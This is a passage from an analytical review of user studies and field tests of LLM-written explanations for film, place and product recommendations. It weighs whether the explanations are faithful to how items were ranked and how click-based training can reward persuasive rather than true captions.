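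When the prompt included the user's details, explanations of popular items averaged between 4.03 and 4.18 over all the quality ratings, close to the 4.15 to 4.51 for personalised recommendations. The recommendations differed much more in quality. On Last.fm, the popularity list had an NDCG of 0.13 over the top ten songs, against 0.32 and 0.38 for the personalised systems. Oshchepkov and Tommasel warn that such explanations could persuade people too well. That worry is reasonable, but the ratings can't show that people would be persuaded, because they came from a single language model rating mostly its own writing.

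### People judging recommendations made for them

In Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), *From latent factors to language*, people did judge their own recommendations. Students and staff at a Belgian university each rated ten films, and 326 of them later evaluated three films that the system recommended to them. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, which splits a large table of ratings into two smaller ones. This version treats each person as a mixture of five types of viewer:

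predicted rating = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + h₄w₄ + h₅w₅

Here wₖ is the rating that type k would give the film, and hₖ is the person's share of type k. The shares add up to 1. If someone is 60% "thrill seeker" and 40% "dark explorer", and those types would rate a film 4.5 and 4.0, the prediction is 4.3. Each number has a clear meaning, so a faithful explanation should be easy to write.

One group of participants received no explanation. For the others, a DeepSeek model wrote explanations from the viewer types, from films the person had liked, or from both. Participants found the explanations based on liked films slightly more transparent than those based on viewer types, both about why the system had recommended the film and about how the system works. Manderlier and colleagues conclude that the most truthful explanations are not always the most effective.

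Their experiment is weak evidence for this. The prompt for the supposedly faithful explanations instructed the language model to spark curiosity and not to mention the weights of the viewer types. One resulting explanation was that *Iron Man* combines action with thoughtful storytelling, which reveals nothing about the calculation. Participants reasonably complained that such text could apply to any film or user.

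The explanations based on liked films may also be more faithful than the paper says. It classes them as unfaithful because the recommender doesn't use past films directly, but the recommender computed each person's shares from their ratings, so a liked film could still have influenced the result. A deletion test like the one by Yao and colleagues would show whether it did.

Explanations made no significant difference to participants' opinions of the films. Participants who received an explanation tended to agree that it made them more likely to watch the film, but these answers have no comparison because the group without explanations could not answer the question.

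Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, made that comparison in a preregistered experiment. They recruited 759 Americans, who marked which of ten popular films they had seen. For each film a participant had seen, GPT-4 Turbo recommended up to four others, stopping at the first one the participant had not seen. Some participants received no explanation, some a generic explanation about the film alone, and some an explanation that connected it to films they had watched. The table gives average answers on a seven-point scale.

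| | No explanation | Generic | Cites viewing history |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How willing are you to watch this recommended movie?" | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Average of questions on transparency, trust and giving feedback | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |

Participants were most willing to watch the recommended film when the explanation cited films they had watched. In a regression that allows for several answers from the same person, citing the viewing history increased willingness by about 0.28 points, which is statistically significant. Generic explanations seemed to be worse than none, but that difference is not significant in the same regression. A repeat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 140 people had results in the same direction but was too small to confirm the finding.

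The group that received no explanation averaged 4.94 out of 7 on questions such as whether the text helped them understand what the recommendation was based on. People can apparently feel they understand a recommendation without receiving a reason for it.

The explanations cited real films that GPT-4 Turbo had used to generate the recommendations, but Feng and colleagues did not test whether removing any of those films would change the recommendation. In Silva's tests, described earlier, language models often cited preferences that had made no difference.

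Participants also reported which films they had watched, but not whether they liked them. An explanation that someone will like a film because she saw *The Godfather* is wrong about her taste if *The Godfather* bored her. Feng and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in a system if they notice that it attributes tastes to them that they don't have. In the 30 follow-up interviews, though, one woman said she trusted the explanations because they mentioned other films she had seen.

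Feng and colleagues also conclude, in both the 2025 and 2026 versions, that more engaged and trusting users benefit especially from explanations that cite their viewing history. The regression in the 2025 version shows that people who watch more films and find recommender systems useful give higher ratings in general, but it does not test whether explanations affect them more.

### A large preference for RecPIE

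Wang, Li and Chen report a much stronger preference, but they asked participants a different question. They surveyed 566 people in California with at least an undergraduate degree. Participants imagined they had visited ten listed places, read five explanations of why they might visit another, and picked the most informative explanation. They did this three times, with different places each time.

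People chose RecPIE's explanations 61.5% of the time, compared with 16.6% for PETER, an older system, and 10.2% for Llama 3 with an ordinary prompt. A version of RecPIE's explainer not trained on the recommendation task got 9.1%, and TallRec got 2.6%. Random picks would have given each 20%.

Wang, Li and Chen acknowledge that no participant was judging a choice of their own, and they describe the result as a measure of how plausible and relevant the explanations seem. Although there were many participants, they all judged the same three sets of five explanations, so the result rests on only 15 texts. However, RecPIE won by similar margins in all three sets, with between 58% and 64% of the choices.

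In three further scenarios, participants wrote their own reasons for visiting a place. RecPIE's explanations covered 39.3% of the topics in those reasons, and the untrained version's covered 38.3%. This one-point difference in coverage seems too small to explain the 52-point difference in preference. The two results come from different scenarios, so the comparison is rough, but people were probably responding mostly to something else, such as the detail or wording of the explanations.

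### SK Telecom's second preference signal

Park, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *More Than What Was Chosen*, describe a system that the Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom tested on real customers. It starts from the idea that purchases are unreliable evidence of taste. In data from Amazon, a language model judged that about 30% of purchases did not follow logically from the customer's history. The researchers therefore train on two signals. Revealed preference is what the customer chose, and coherent preference is what would make sense given earlier choices. Training works as follows:

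1. The researchers take a customer's history, the item she chose next, and two random items that she did not choose.
2. A large language model writes a reason why she would buy each of the three, and scores from 1 to 7 how coherent it is with her history.
3. A smaller model learns to prefer the chosen item to the other two, and the more coherent of those two to the less coherent one.
4. If the chosen item is less coherent than an alternative, a weight reduces how much the smaller model learns from that comparison.

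The weight for the chosen item c against another item o is

w = Φ((μ_c − μ_o) / √(σ_c² + σ_o²))

where μ is an item's coherence score after an adjustment by another small model, σ is the uncertainty in that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Two equally coherent items give a weight of 0.5, and a less coherent choice gives a lower one. In the examples that the paper plots, the average weights lie between about 0.47 and 0.60, so the correction seems to be mild.

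If the sunscreen shopper buys a garden hose for a neighbour, this system will learn less from that purchase. That may be sensible for predicting what she will buy next, but it has the same weakness as the rationale-first recommender's filter, described earlier, because a purchase can look incoherent and still have a good reason. The scoring instructions cover logical consistency and persuasiveness. Seven experts' scores correlated with the model's at 0.71, which shows that they largely agree on what sounds coherent. Park and colleagues had no reasons from the customers themselves for comparison.

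In August and November 2025, SK Telecom randomly assigned customers to one of four systems that each showed a single recommendation. Two of the systems displayed a reason with it, and the other two apparently did not. The last column is based on the assumption that customers clicked before they bought.

| System | Reason shown | Clicks per 100 views | Purchases per 100 views | Purchases per 100 clicks |
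|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random recommendations | apparently not | 9.90 | 1.58 | 16 |
| Conventional model | apparently not | 9.34 | 2.01 | 22 |
| Language model without the second signal | yes | 13.56 | 1.81 | 13 |
| Full system | yes | 15.03 | 2.60 | 17 |

The paper's abstract reports a 1.65-fold improvement in the click-through rate, the share of views that lead to a click, but the figures in the table give 1.61 (15.03 / 9.34). The language model without the second signal achieved about three quarters of the increase over the conventional model, so the new training method accounts for at most about a quarter. That contribution is uncertain because the language model without the second signal ran for only about two weeks and had 6,500 views, and because the significance test treats every view as independent, although one customer may account for several.

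These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the reasons, because the language models both displayed reasons and recommended different products from the conventional model. SK Telecom did not report a test that showed the same product with and without a reason.

The purchase results are a reason for some caution about clicks. The conventional model got slightly fewer clicks than random recommendations but more purchases. The simpler language model got 45% more clicks than the conventional model but no more purchases. Perhaps its reasons attracted people who looked at the items and decided not to buy them. The full system did increase purchases, so its extra clicks did not all come from people who were merely curious, but that doesn't show that its reasons were true.

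### Why clicks reward persuasion

Suppose a shop shows a sunscreen to 3,000 shoppers, randomly split into three equal groups. Of the 1,000 shoppers in each group, 100 click when there is no caption, 120 when the caption is "This is our best seller", and 150 when it is "You prefer natural ingredients". The shop ranks the sunscreen first for everyone because of its sales, so only the best-seller caption gives the real reason. A system that learns from clicks will still learn to write the caption about ingredients, because clicks measure how a caption affects shoppers, who can't see how the ranking was made.

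The clicks don't show that the ingredients caption is true of the shoppers either. About 100 of the 150 would presumably have clicked without it. The other 50 or so would not have, so the caption helped cause their clicks, but some of them may never have thought about ingredients before reading it. An explanation can therefore be false when the system writes it and become part of the reason for the choice once someone reads it.

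It's also possible that any reason would have worked. Manderlier and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology experiment in which people were more likely to agree to a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. If the same thing happened here, the caption would have worked without mentioning ingredients. Comparing it with an equally long caption about texture would help to test this.

The next version of the recommender uses the shopper's click on a natural sunscreen as data. It recommends more natural products, and her history now gives more support to the same explanation. If a researcher asks why she clicked, she may repeat the caption, much as participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave reasons for choosing faces they had not picked. Neither her clicks nor her account is then independent evidence of whether the explanation is correct.

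A shop could test whether explanations persuade customers, separately from whether they are accurate, by generating them for all customers but hiding them from a random group. The difference in clicks between the groups would measure persuasion. To test accuracy, the shop could vary prices or ingredients for the group that never saw the explanations, and check whether each shopper responds to the factor given in their hidden explanation.

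### Explanations that help people decide

Some explanations may be useful even if they don't report why the model chose an item. A shopper usually needs to know whether a sunscreen will suit her rather than why it came first in a list. A shop assistant can help with that without knowing why the manager put it on the front shelf. A separate explainer like LLMXRec's, which receives only the chosen item and information about the customer, could help in the same way.

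People use explanations to judge whether a recommendation suits them. One man interviewed by Feng and colleagues had no interest in the recommended films and said that he "felt like I understood the movies weren't for me". The explanations had helped him, although his answers would lower the average willingness to watch. In the Belgian study, participants rated whether the explanation helped them judge if they would like the film, and the median was 4 out of 5 in all three groups that received one.

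Whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question. A helpful explanation should lead people to watch more of the films they will enjoy and fewer of the others. In an invented example, suppose 100 people are considering a film and 50 of them would enjoy it.

| Explanation | Viewers who enjoy it | Viewers who don't | Total viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Helpful | 35 | 10 | 45 |
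| Merely persuasive | 35 | 35 | 70 |

A platform that judged explanations by the number of viewers would choose the persuasive explanation and rank the helpful one below no explanation. None of the user studies above asked people about a recommended film after an explanation had led them to watch it, and SK Telecom reports purchases but not returns or later satisfaction. Explanations that include drawbacks would probably do better in a study that measured satisfaction after people had watched or bought something. RecPIE already generates a reason against choosing each place, which it uses as an input to its predictor.

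This defence holds only if what the explanation says about the product is true and it doesn't attribute tastes to people that they don't have. Wang and Liu's examples show that an explanation can meet the first condition and fail the second. The wording matters too. "You might like this because" introduces a claim about how well the product suits the shopper. An explainer with no access to the ranking has no basis for writing "We recommended this because", since that introduces a claim about the ranking.

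The reason for a ranking can also matter to a shopper's decision. If the sunscreen came first because the shop earns more from it, a true sentence about its ingredients leaves out something most shoppers would want to know. Ranking by popularity is less troubling, but people may still give less weight to a product everyone sees than to one picked for them. A caption can include both the reason for the ranking and facts about the product: "This is our best seller. It is made with plant-based ingredients and is 30% off this week."
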